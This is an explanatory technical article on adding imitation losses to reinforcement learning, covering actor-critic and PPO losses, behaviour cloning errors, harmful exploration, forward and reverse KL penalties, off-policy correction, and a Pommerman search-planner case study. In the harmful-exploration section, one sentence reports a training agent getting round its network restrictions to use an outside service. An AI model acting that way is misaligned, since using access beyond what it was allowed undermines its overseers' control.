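# Imitation losses in reinforcement learning from human and machine demonstrators

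## Reinforcement learning, imitation and harmful exploration

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to better scores. In imitation learning, the program learns without a score, using examples of a *demonstrator* doing the task to predict what the demonstrator would do. The demonstrator can be a person, a search program or another trained network, and need not be especially good at the task. Many researchers train on both signals at once, mostly to save time, but also because unguided trial and error includes mistakes that injure people or wreck equipment.

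### One small game

In a simple example, a strip has five squares, numbered 0 to 4. Square 0 is a pit and square 4 holds a prize. A counter starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right each turn until it reaches an end. The reward is +1 for reaching the prize, −1 for reaching the pit, and 0 for all other moves.

The *state* is the counter's position, the *action* is a move left or right, and the *reward* is whatever the game gives after a move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the game. Many tasks multiply later rewards by a discount factor just below 1, so that earlier rewards count more, but the strip game does not. The *policy* is the learner's rule for assigning a probability to each action in each state. An untrained learner has no information favoring either direction, so its policy is 50/50 on every square.

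Under that policy the expected return from square 2 is 0, because the counter is as likely to end in the pit as at the prize. The expected return is +0.5 from square 3 and −0.5 from square 1. The *critic* is the network that estimates these returns from experience. Its estimates are used to calculate the *advantage*, or how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as A(a, s) = Q(a, s) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and V is the expected return from s under the current policy. Moving right from square 2 leads from a square worth 0 to one worth +0.5, so its advantage is +0.5, while moving left has an advantage of −0.5.

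*Policy gradient* training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of worse ones. Each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely, scaled by the advantage A: ∇ log π(a|s) · A, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s. Suppose the policy keeps a score for each action on each square and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. With a step size of 1, one sampled move right from square 2 then raises the probability of "right" on that square from 50 to about 62 per cent.

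### The actor-critic loss

Training software usually minimises a quantity, the *loss*, so the rule above appears with its sign reversed. Methods that train a policy (the actor) and a critic together add three terms. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, give the customary weights:

L = 1.0 · L_policy + 0.5 · L_value − 0.01 · H

The policy term is −log π(a|s) · A. The value term is the squared difference between the return that followed and the critic's estimate of it. H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It is about 0.69 for a 50/50 choice between two actions and 0 when one action is certain. Because the formula subtracts H, an even spread lowers the loss a little. Mnih and colleagues found that this improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling early on a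 poor fixed choice. In the strip game, the entropy term also keeps some probability on moves towards the pit.

Two algorithms built on this loss recur in work on imitation. Mnih and colleagues introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which runs many copies of the learner in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. The learners send their updates to one shared network without waiting for one another. At any given moment they encounter unrelated states, which makes the stream of experience steadier and stabilises training, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains.

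*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes several passes over each batch of experience but uses clipping to remove the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a narrow band around its old value, for instance between 0.8 and 1.2 times that value. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still opens its technical background with PPO.

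Both algorithms assume that the current policy, or a very recent version of it, chose the actions. If something else chose them, such as a demonstrator, the experience is *off-policy data* and biases the policy gradient unless the method corrects for it.

### Behaviour cloning and its errors

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, without using reward. It is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there.

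Unlike a label, which has no effect on the next photograph, an action affects the next state. Suppose a demonstrator plays the strip game by walking from square 2 to 3 to 4. The recordings cover only squares 2 and 3. If a clone slips left once from square 2, it lands on square 1. It has no data for that square, so it has to guess its next move beside a pit. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states that the learner reaches by itself is called *distribution shift*.

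Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a clone that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's states can make as many as T²ε expected mistakes over a task of T steps, because an error at any step can spoil all the remaining ones. For an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the bound allows 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the clone stayed in familiar states.

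Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. The guarantee improves to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong move can worsen the outcome if the demonstrator acts from then on. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, u is small and errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. When a mistake is irreversible, u can grow with T and the improvement disappears. DAgger also has to let a half-trained learner act in the environment, so it suits tasks where mistakes do little harm and safety matters least. Ross and colleagues allow the demonstrator to choose some of the actions during early data collection, which reduces the risk.

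Foster, Block and Misra (2024) disputed how general the quadratic growth is. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they proved that cloning from recordings alone can achieve linear growth, and that querying the demonstrator cannot do better without further assumptions. For a demonstrator without randomness, their result requires one policy shared across all time steps, a logarithmic loss, and a network that can represent the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall, adjusted for task length, did not grow as the task got longer.

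The last requirement matters a great deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that observe only part of the situation and so cannot match their demonstrators. In that setting, cloning's errors did grow strongly with task length, and DAgger's grew less. Comparison with Foster's experiments suggested that the cause was the mismatch more than a shortage of data. For continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a joint's motion, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a clone's prediction error can satisfy a standard bound and still compound as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps. Recordings may therefore be enough for a learner that can reproduce its demonstrator exactly, but there is no such guarantee for a robot arm or for a learner with a worse view than its demonstrator.

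Cloning has a second limit, which more data will not remove. As Kartal and colleagues note, a clone normally performs no better than its demonstrator. The loss is lowest when the clone copies the demonstrator exactly, including its bad habits, and cloning uses no reward to distinguish good habits from bad ones. There are a few exceptions. For example, if a demonstrator takes the correct action nine times in ten and errs at random otherwise, a clone that always takes the most likely action will do better. But the clone will still copy mistakes that the demonstrator makes consistently.

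### Harmful exploration

*Harmful exploration* means damaging or irreversible acts that a learner commits while trying out actions during training. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated test environments, with the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and may hit someone nearby. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter term, "catastrophic action", for anything that a human overseer would find unacceptable even at the very start of training. For example, an overseer could tolerate a car driving too slowly while it learns, but not hitting a pedestrian even once.

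Such acts are hard to avoid because the learner normally learns that they are harmful by taking them. A policy-gradient update needs an action that the learner took and an estimate of how that action turned out, and the critic learns the pit's value from games that ended there. Before the first fall, the learner has no evidence that a move left from square 1 is worse than a move left from square 3. The untrained policy ends half its games in the pit. By chance, a learner might reach the prize several times first and come to favour moving right without ever falling, but it would have learned nothing about the pit, and its policy would still give the fatal move some probability. To learn that the move is fatal without making it, the learner needs experience of a similar action, a simulator, a model of the environment, or a demonstrator.

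A heavy penalty does not solve the problem either. Saunders and colleagues defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes (in Pong, letting the paddle near the bottom of the screen) and had a human block them at first. For one group of learners, they then replaced the blocking with a penalty for each catastrophe, which in Pong was larger than the total reward the game could give. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, they continued because the network forgot what it had learned about catastrophes as they grew rarer, and had to cause more of them to relearn it.

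Other learners stayed protected because, after about four and a half hours of human blocking, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over for the rest of the run. These learners had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers had picked catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, which favours the method. They also doubted that imitation would be enough by itself, because although a policy cloned from a careful human starts out much safer than a random one, any deviation from the human can be dangerous, and later reinforcement learning can bring the dangerous behaviour back.

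Most of this research takes place in games and simulators, where a "death" harms nobody but represents an event that would cause harm. The problem also occurs outside them. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got round its network restrictions and used an outside service, according to the Press Trust of India's report "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs".

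### Three measures of harm

A method may be called "safer" because it commits fewer harmful acts during training, because its finished policy commits fewer, or because its average reward is higher. Only the first measures harmful exploration. *SHAPO* (2026) states that the main aim of safe exploration is to keep the total cost of all the policies produced during training low while still ending with a high reward.

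Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported all three for five algorithms, averaged over the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO. CPO is designed to keep harm under a set limit at every update, and the "adaptive penalty" versions increase the penalty for harm until the policy meets the limit. All figures are relative to plain PPO.

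| Algorithm | Return of the finished policy | Its harm above the limit | Harm rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The algorithm with the highest return also exceeded the limit most. PPO with an adaptive penalty finished with under 3 per cent of plain PPO's excess harm, but its rate of harm over the whole of training was about a quarter of plain PPO's. Part of that gap arises because the middle column counts only harm beyond the permitted limit, while the last column counts all harm. *CRAX* (2026) shows a similar gap. On one simulated humanoid task, every method met the safety limit at the end of training, but all except one exceeded it during training.

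Reward is the least informative of the three. If the strip game has a time limit and an unfinished game gets a reward of 0, a learner that averages 0.8 over 100 games may have won 80 and run out of time in 20, or won 90 and fallen into the pit in 10. When harmful acts increase reward, a learner can score higher by doing more harm. In a simulated tutoring system in *MC-CPO* (2026), an unconstrained learner reached a return of 0.999 while breaking the rules in nearly every episode, whereas the safe policy reached 0.600. A filter applied only at evaluation did not change the violations in training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports trained drone and air-hockey policies that scored higher because they still violated their constraints. Reward is a better guide to harm when the harmful act also loses the game, as when a player in Pommerman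 blows itself up, but it still does not distinguish harm from other ways of losing.

### Imitation as an auxiliary loss

An *auxiliary loss* is an extra loss term that trains the network on a side task alongside the main one. For example, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2018), in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL*, had an A3C learner predict how close it was to the end of the game, so the network could learn from every step even though the game gave a reward only at the end. An *imitation loss* is an auxiliary loss whose side task is to predict the demonstrator's action. It is multiplied by the *imitation weight*, λ, and added to the reinforcement learning loss.

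Such a loss differs from a *takeover*, in which the demonstrator's action replaces the learner's in the environment, as the human's did in the Atari experiments. A takeover can stop a harmful act before it happens, whereas an imitation loss only makes the act less likely after the next update, and only if the demonstrator would have done something better. The protection it gives therefore depends on the demonstrator. Researchers have used shallow search planners, recordings of people operating robots, human drivers with a hand on the controls, networks already trained on related tasks, policies trained specifically for safety, vision-language models that judge a scene from images and text, and large language models that teach smaller ones.

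## What an added imitation loss does to a policy

With an imitation loss added, the learner minimises

L = L_RL + λ · L_IM, where L_IM = −log π(a_D|s)

L_RL is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, such as the actor-critic loss, and a_D is the demonstrator's action in state s. L_IM is the *cross-entropy* between the policy and the demonstrator's choice. It is 0 when the policy gives a_D a probability of 1, about 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Kartal and colleagues used this form for their search planner, with λ set to 1 without tuning. For robot arms, whose actions are continuous, *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) used the squared distance between the learner's action and the demonstrator's.

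### The gradient

Written in terms of the policy's softmax scores z, the loss is

L_IM = −z_D + log Σ exp(z_b)

where z_D is the score of the demonstrator's action and the sum runs over all actions. A small increase in z_a raises the second part by π(a) times that increase. It lowers the first part only if a is the demonstrator's action. So the gradient is

∂L_IM/∂z_a = π(a) − 1[a = a_D]

where the bracket equals 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. Training moves the scores against the gradient. The demonstrator's action gains λ(1 − π(a_D)) times the step size, and every other action loses λπ(a) times the step size.

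Suppose an untrained learner in the strip game stands on square 1, next to the pit, and the demonstrator chooses "right" there. With λ and the step size both at 1, one update raises the score of "right" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "left" by 0.5. The probability of stepping into the pit drops from 50 to about 27 per cent. This update doesn't require the learner to have fallen in before or to estimate the penalty for falling.

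That is also the method's weakness, because the gradient does not include Q. Suppose a state has three available actions (the demonstrator's, a better one and a lethal one) and the policy gives each a probability of one third. The same update raises the demonstrator's action to 58 per cent and cuts both the better action and the lethal one to 21 per cent.

When the probabilities are unequal, an imitation update most reduces the score of the action that the policy already favours. As a result, the loss can temporarily raise the probability of a lethal action that the demonstrator avoids, even though it always lowers that action's score. For example, if the policy gives 0.90 to the better action and 0.05 to each of the others, one update lowers the better action's score so much that the lethal action's probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.09. Further imitation updates reverse the rise as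 the policy shifts towards the demonstrator's action.

### One state, three actions

The gradient describes a single update. To see where training ends up, take one state with three actions worth 1 (the best), 0 (the demonstrator's) and −1 (lethal). The learner knows these values and picks the policy that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) + λ · log π(a_D)

The log term depends only on p, the probability of the demonstrator's action. Whatever probability is left over earns most on the best action, so the lethal action gets none. If Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the demonstrator's, the learner is maximising Q_best − pΔ + λ log p. The slope of this expression is λ/p − Δ, which reaches zero at

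p = λ/Δ

as long as Δ is larger than λ. If it is not, the expression keeps rising until p = 1 and the learner simply copies the demonstrator. The learner gives up pΔ of reward, which is λ in one case and Δ in the other, or min(λ, Δ) for short.

With λ = 0.1, the learner still takes the demonstrator's action with probability 0.1 and takes the best action with probability 0.9. It loses 0.1 of reward per visit, which is a small loss if the demonstrator's action is only mediocre.

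If the demonstrator picks the lethal action instead, the gap is 2, so the lethal action keeps a probability of 0.05. A learner that visits this state 20 times survives all 20 visits with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The learner with the mediocre demonstrator only wastes a tenth of its moves, yet both learners have an expected reward of 0.9 per visit.

A larger penalty for death makes the lethal action less likely, but only in proportion to the penalty. With a penalty of 100, the action's probability p falls to about 0.001, and the learner survives 20 visits about 98 per cent of the time. Raising survival to 99 per cent takes a penalty of roughly 200. No finite penalty brings p to zero, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

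*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a general bound for a demonstrator that spreads its choices over several actions. The optimal policy chooses an action other than the best one with probability at most λ(1 − π_D(best))/Δ, where π_D is the demonstrator's policy and Δ is now the gap between the best action and the next best. The paper studies language models that choose between ways of solving a problem, where the bound means that a weak penalty cannot preserve variety. For a learner with a poor demonstrator, the same bound means that a weak penalty cannot pull the policy far from the best action, provided that the rewards are right.

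This analysis is a one-step idealisation. A real learner has to estimate Q, and in a longer task the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so small losses at many steps can add up. The states share one network, so an imitation update in one state changes the policy in others. The entropy term puts some probability back on the lethal action. Most importantly, the calculation gives the policy at the end of training, when the learner has already learned that the lethal action is worth −1. Harmful exploration happens earlier, while the critic's estimates are still poor, and the gradient better describes the imitation loss's effect on the policy then.

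### The two directions of KL divergence

Many methods compare the policy with all of the demonstrator's probabilities instead of with a single action. They usually measure the difference with the *KL divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

KL(p‖q) averages the log-ratio over p, so swapping p and q changes the result. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) calls KL(π_D‖π) the *forward* KL and KL(π‖π_D) the *reverse* KL, where π is the policy being trained.

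Cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the demonstrator's entropy. The learner cannot change that entropy, so cross-entropy and the forward KL have the same gradient. The imitation loss is therefore the forward KL for a demonstrator that puts all its probability on one action.

The reverse KL has a different optimum. At the maximum of Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖π_D), moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/π_D(a)) is the same for every action, which gives

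π(a) ∝ π_D(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a short proof. For the forward KL, Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived

π(a) = λ · π_D(a) / (c − Q(a))

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They were analysing AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for go, chess and shogi, and the role of π_D fell to the program's own network, whose move probabilities guide its search.

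Suppose the demonstrator takes the best action with probability 0.10, the mediocre one with 0.89 and the lethal one with 0.01, and the values are still 1, 0 and −1. The two formulas then give these policies:

| Penalty | λ | Best action | Mediocre action | Lethal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.0008 |
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.0024 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.0000000002 |
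| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.088 | 0.0005 |

As an action's value falls, its probability shrinks exponentially with the reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion to the value's distance from c with the forward KL. At λ = 0.1, the forward KL leaves about a 1 per cent chance of death over 20 visits, while the reverse KL leaves about four in a billion. If the learner's value estimates are accurate, the reverse KL is much better at discarding a demonstrator's rare lethal mistakes.

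The forward and reverse KL also differ on actions that the demonstrator never takes. If π_D(a) is 0, any probability on that action makes the reverse KL infinite, so the optimal policy excludes it no matter how high its estimated value. The forward KL grows when the policy drops an action the demonstrator takes, but it adds no separate penalty for new actions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the forward-KL optimum can put probability on outcomes that the reference policy never produces, if those outcomes have the highest reward. This happens in the one-state example, where the best action got a probability of 0.9 even though the demonstrator never took it.

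If the demonstrator never takes lethal actions, the reverse KL rules them out, even when the critic wrongly rates them highly. But it also rules out any good action that the demonstrator never takes. If the learner has only one recorded action per state, the reverse KL permits only exact copying, whatever the value of λ. It is useful only when the demonstrator gives a probability for every action, which usually means the demonstrator is a network.

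The reverse KL strictly excludes an action only if the demonstrator gives it zero probability. A softmax network gives every action a positive probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy then does too. For an action the demonstrator takes 1 per cent of the time, the exclusion depends on the critic being roughly right. If the critic wrongly rated the lethal action at 2 instead of −1, the reverse KL with λ = 0.1 would raise its probability from the demonstrator's 1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

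The penalty and its gradient can also become very large for actions to which the fitted demonstrator assigns almost no probability, because the log-ratio grows without limit as π_D(a) approaches zero. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that such penalties could make training slow and unstable and lead to a worse policy when the demonstrator was a commonly used type of model fitted to recordings. They fixed this by using non-parametric models, which base their predictions directly on the stored recordings.

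The reverse KL also changes the scores differently from the forward KL during training. Amos gives its gradient as π(a) times the amount by which the action's log-ratio, log(π(a)/π_D(a)), exceeds the policy's average log-ratio. For an untrained policy that gives each of the three actions probability 1/3, the reverse KL lowers the lethal action's score by 0.75 per unit of step size (at λ = 1) and barely moves the best action's. The forward KL lowers the lethal action's score by 0.32 and the best action's by 0.23. Unlike the loss on a single action, both gradients can distinguish lethal alternatives from harmless ones, but only to the extent that the demonstrator does.

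Textbooks often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it settles on one of several good options, and the forward KL "mass-covering", because it spreads over all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds when the policy is too simple to match its target, but not necessarily for flexible policies trained on reward. For those, λ and the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities matter more than the direction of the KL. By their rule for the reverse KL, two options are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals λ times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference policy. In the three-action example this happens at λ ≈ 0.46, with the mediocre action more likely above that value and the best action more likely below it. Language models commonly use very low weights. At λ = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal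 answers about 10⁴³ times more likely than the other.

Experiments have not settled which direction works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse KL gave better results for a small language model learning mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept its answers too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that the forward KL worked clearly better, using a reference that was only a rough modification of the learner's own policy. It attributes this to the reverse KL forcing the learner to copy a poor target closely, while the forward KL only stopped it from discarding options that were reasonably probable under the target. If so, the forward KL would suit demonstrators of doubtful quality, but neither experiment used a separate demonstrator, and both explanations came after the results.

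### When the demonstrator also acts

In many systems, the demonstrator not only supplies an action to copy but also controls the agent in place of the policy. The resulting experience is off-policy, which biases the policy gradient.

The effect is easiest to see in the loss. When the action is the demonstrator's, the policy term −A · log π(a|s) is the imitation loss again, with the advantage A as its weight. Adding the real imitation loss gives

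−(A + λ) · log π(a_D|s)

Suppose the demonstrator in the strip game steps from square 1 into the pit and dies. The return is −1 and the critic's estimate was −0.5, so A is −0.5. With λ = 0.1, the total weight is −0.4 and the learner becomes less likely to repeat the move. With λ = 1, the total weight is +0.5 and the learner becomes more likely to repeat it, even though it was fatal.

A constant error in the critic's expected return cancels out over many samples and only adds noise if the learner chose the action, but it does not cancel if the demonstrator did. In that case, a critic that underestimates the return by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the imitation weight. The takeovers can themselves cause critic errors, because if the demonstrator wins from square 2 every time, the critic will learn that the square is worth 1, when the untrained learner's own expected return from there is 0.

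The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each sample by π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), the learner's probability of the action divided by the demonstrator's. An action gets less weight if the demonstrator takes it more often than the learner would, and more weight if the demonstrator takes it less often. If the learner's probability is 0.5 and the demonstrator's is 0.01, the sample gets a weight of 50. The states need correcting as well, because the demonstrator leads the learner to states it would not reach alone. This requires multiplying the ratios across the whole sequence, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that such ratios can become arbitrarily large, and that clipping them limits the influence of rare events but discards information about them.

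PPO has a similar problem. If the learner gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.01, the usual clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 0.012, however good the action was. In *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy*, Bonetta, Merler and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to split the updates, using the PPO policy loss for the learner's own actions and an imitation loss for the demonstrator's.

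Removing the clipping can make training unstable. LUFFY, a method that mixes a demonstrator's solutions into the training of language models, removed it so that the learner could move further towards unfamiliar actions. In *MOER*'s (2026) experiments, LUFFY became unstable late in training. With four update steps per batch, it collapsed halfway through, as its performance worsened and its output became increasingly random. *MOER*'s method, which keeps the clipping for the learner's own output, stayed stable in both settings.

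In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the ratio instead. They trained an off-road driving policy in simulation and then used it to drive a full-size vehicle. For recorded demonstrator actions, they divide the learner's probability by the demonstrator's. They update the learner only if the demonstrator's return was higher than the critic's estimate of the learner's return, and they stop once the learner's probability exceeds 1.5 times the demonstrator's. The first condition removes the negative weights and, if the critic is accurate, stops the learner from copying a move into the pit. However, the ratio also scales the gradient. If the learner gives an action a probability of 0.01 and the demonstrator gives it 0.9, the gradient is only about a hundredth of what plain cross-entropy would give at the same weight, so the method is slow to teach actions to which the learner gives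 very low probability.

Wu and colleagues freeze the critic during demonstrator updates, so that its estimates reflect only the learner's behavior. Bonetta and colleagues train it on all the data, including the demonstrator's, because in a task with rare rewards the demonstrator's actions may be the only ones that succeed. Freezing the critic keeps the demonstrator's data from biasing the advantage estimates, but a critic that was never trained on a success provides little information about which actions lead to one.

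### Fixed, decaying and constraint-based weights

If λ is fixed, the imitation loss biases the policy toward the demonstrator however long training lasts. In the one-state example, the demonstrator's action keeps a probability of λ/Δ, which lowers the learner's expected reward. Nair and colleagues observed that a constant cloning loss keeps a robot policy from improving much beyond its demonstrator, so they switched the loss off wherever the critic gave the learner's own action a higher value.

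Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, illustrate the problem with a single learned number, θ. The main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss, weighted by λ, is θ². Starting from θ = −20, both losses pull θ upwards, so the auxiliary loss helps. Once θ passes zero, the auxiliary loss pulls it back. Training therefore stops short of the target of 10, at θ = 5 with λ = 1 and at about 9.1 with λ = 0.1. With a constant λ, getting closer to the target means getting less help at the beginning, when help is most useful.

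The obvious answer is to let the weight λ decay, since the reward that the learner gives up falls towards zero along with it. If the demonstrator is dangerous, the speed of the decay matters. With the lethal demonstrator and λ fixed at 0.1, the learner has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100 visits. If λ instead starts at 0.1 and halves after every 20 visits, the learner has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and most of the danger falls in the first 20 visits. A slower decay may not be enough. In Grill and colleagues' account of AlphaZero, the weight on the network's suggestions shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulated games. If a learner's weight shrank at that rate with each real visit, the risks would add up without limit and the learner would eventually die. AlphaZero can use this rate safely because its search takes place inside a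 simulation.

With a good demonstrator, decaying λ has the opposite danger. The imitation loss may have kept the learner away from the pit so well that the critic never learned to give the pit a low value. Once λ is close to zero, nothing holds down the probability of moving into the pit, and the entropy term pushes it back up. A schedule based on the number of steps lowers λ even if the learner can't yet avoid the pit without the imitation loss.

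Constraint-based methods set the imitation weight from the results of training. *TGRL* (2023) requires the learner to earn at least as much reward as a second policy trained on reward alone. It starts from a base weight w and uses w/(1 + μ), where the multiplier μ rises while the reward-only policy earns more. With w = 1 and μ = 9, the effective imitation weight is 0.1. If the demonstrator is a hindrance, its influence shrinks without a schedule chosen in advance. But if the reward-only policy gathers its own experience in the environment, it makes the unguided mistakes that the demonstrator was meant to prevent.

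*Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019) also adjusts its multiplier during training, but its constraint limits how far the learner can move from the demonstrator. The simplest such constraint would require the learner to give the demonstrator's action a probability of at least, say, 0.05. This is harmless if the demonstrator is mediocre, but if its action is lethal, the constraint is worse than a fixed weight because the minimum probability stays the same however bad the action is. If the lethal action is worth −100, a fixed λ of 0.1 lets its probability drop to 0.001, while the constraint holds it at 0.05 by letting the effective weight grow to about 5. A constraint on reward therefore suits a demonstrator of unknown quality better than a constraint on distance, which suits one that people already have reason to trust.

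## A search planner as demonstrator in the game Pommerman

Bilal Kartal, Pablo Hernandez-Leal, Matthew Taylor and colleagues at Borealis AI, a Canadian research institute, added an imitation loss to A3C. Their demonstrator was a search program that won fewer than half of its games. They expected it to help anyway because it rarely blew itself up, which untrained players of Pommerman do constantly. They described the method in a 2018 workshop paper, in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (April 2019), and in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019).

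### The game and its rewards

Pommerman is based on the console game Bomberman. In the standard version, four players start in the corners of an 11×11 board of open passages, wood and rigid walls. On each step, a player moves in one of four directions, stays put or places a bomb. The bomb explodes 10 steps later. Its flames last two steps, burn away wood and kill any player they touch, including the one who placed the bomb. Wood usually separates the players at the start, so a player must bomb through it before attacking anyone. A game lasts at most 800 steps.

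In the experiments, the learner got +1 for a win and −1 for anything else, including a tie, with no reward before the end of the game. This reward can be a poor measure of how well the learner played. If an opponent blows itself up, the learner gets +1 even if it was only wandering around a corner. If the learner plays well for 300 steps and then walks into its own flames, it gets −1 for the whole game.

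A learner can avoid most of this trouble by never placing a bomb. In 2018, Kartal and colleagues tried two algorithms that learn action values instead of a policy, and both learned only "coward" strategies of this kind. The discount factor of 0.999 also favors such strategies, because from the first move a tie at step 800 is worth about −0.45, while a death at step 12 is worth −0.99. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Pommerman* and reported that PPO did not learn to play successfully against the simulator's built-in player without extra intermediate rewards and very large batches. They attributed this partly to the bomb action, which is correlated with losing but necessary for winning.

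### How deadly random play is

Kartal and colleagues calculated how often a player that moves at random dies from its own bomb, and *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) gives the full derivation. The calculation assumes that the player has just placed its only bomb and is standing on it, and that nothing else on the board changes. The player has nine steps left and five actions to choose from at each step (four moves and staying put), so there are 5⁹, or 1,953,125, equally likely action sequences.

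The calculation counts how many of these sequences end on each cell. A cell's count at step t is the sum, over every action that leads there, of the count at step t − 1 for the cell where the action was taken. A move into a wall counts as staying put. The bomb's cell needs separate treatment because a player that steps off the bomb cannot step back on. The probability of suicide is the number of sequences that end within reach of the flames, divided by 5⁹.

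On a typical starting board, this probability was 0.39, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38 for the four corners. Gao and colleagues suggest that a player may need eight bombs to reach an enemy. At 0.4 per bomb, the chance of surviving all eight is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 per cent. In the middle of an empty board, the safest possible position, the probability is 0.16, which still gives only about a 25 per cent chance of surviving eight bombs.

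The worst case is a corridor with wood on both sides and a bomb powerful enough to fill it with flames. The player has to make the right move nine times in a row, so only one sequence in 5⁹ lets it survive. A learner moving at random would need about two million attempts, on average, to survive once. Even then it wouldn't get any reward, because the game would still be going on.

The calculation slightly understates the danger because it includes only the player's position when the bomb explodes, and a random player can still walk into the flames a step later. It also assumes an untrained policy and a static board. It gives a reason to expect learners to die often early in training, but it does not measure how often they did.

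### Monte Carlo tree search

The demonstrator was *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a planning method that became prominent through its success in go. It involves no training. Before each move, the program tries out many possible futures in a simulator and stores the results in a tree, in which each node is a position and each branch is an action. One pass has four stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising branches until it reaches a position with an untried action.
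2. *Expansion.* It takes that action and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. *Rollout.* It plays on from there with random moves for every player, up to a depth limit.
4. *Back-propagation.* It adds the result to the running average of every position along the path.

In the first stage, the program chooses the action with the highest value of

UCB(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C · √(ln n(s) / n(s′))

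where Q(s, a) is the average result of the action so far, n(s) is the number of visits to the current position, n(s′) is the number of visits to the position the action leads to, and C is √2. The second term favors actions that the program has rarely tried. Suppose it has visited a position 50 times. One action has an average of 0.2 over 30 tries and another has −0.1 over five tries. Their scores are 0.71 and 1.15, so the program tries the apparently worse action next. After the last pass, it plays the action with the most visits.

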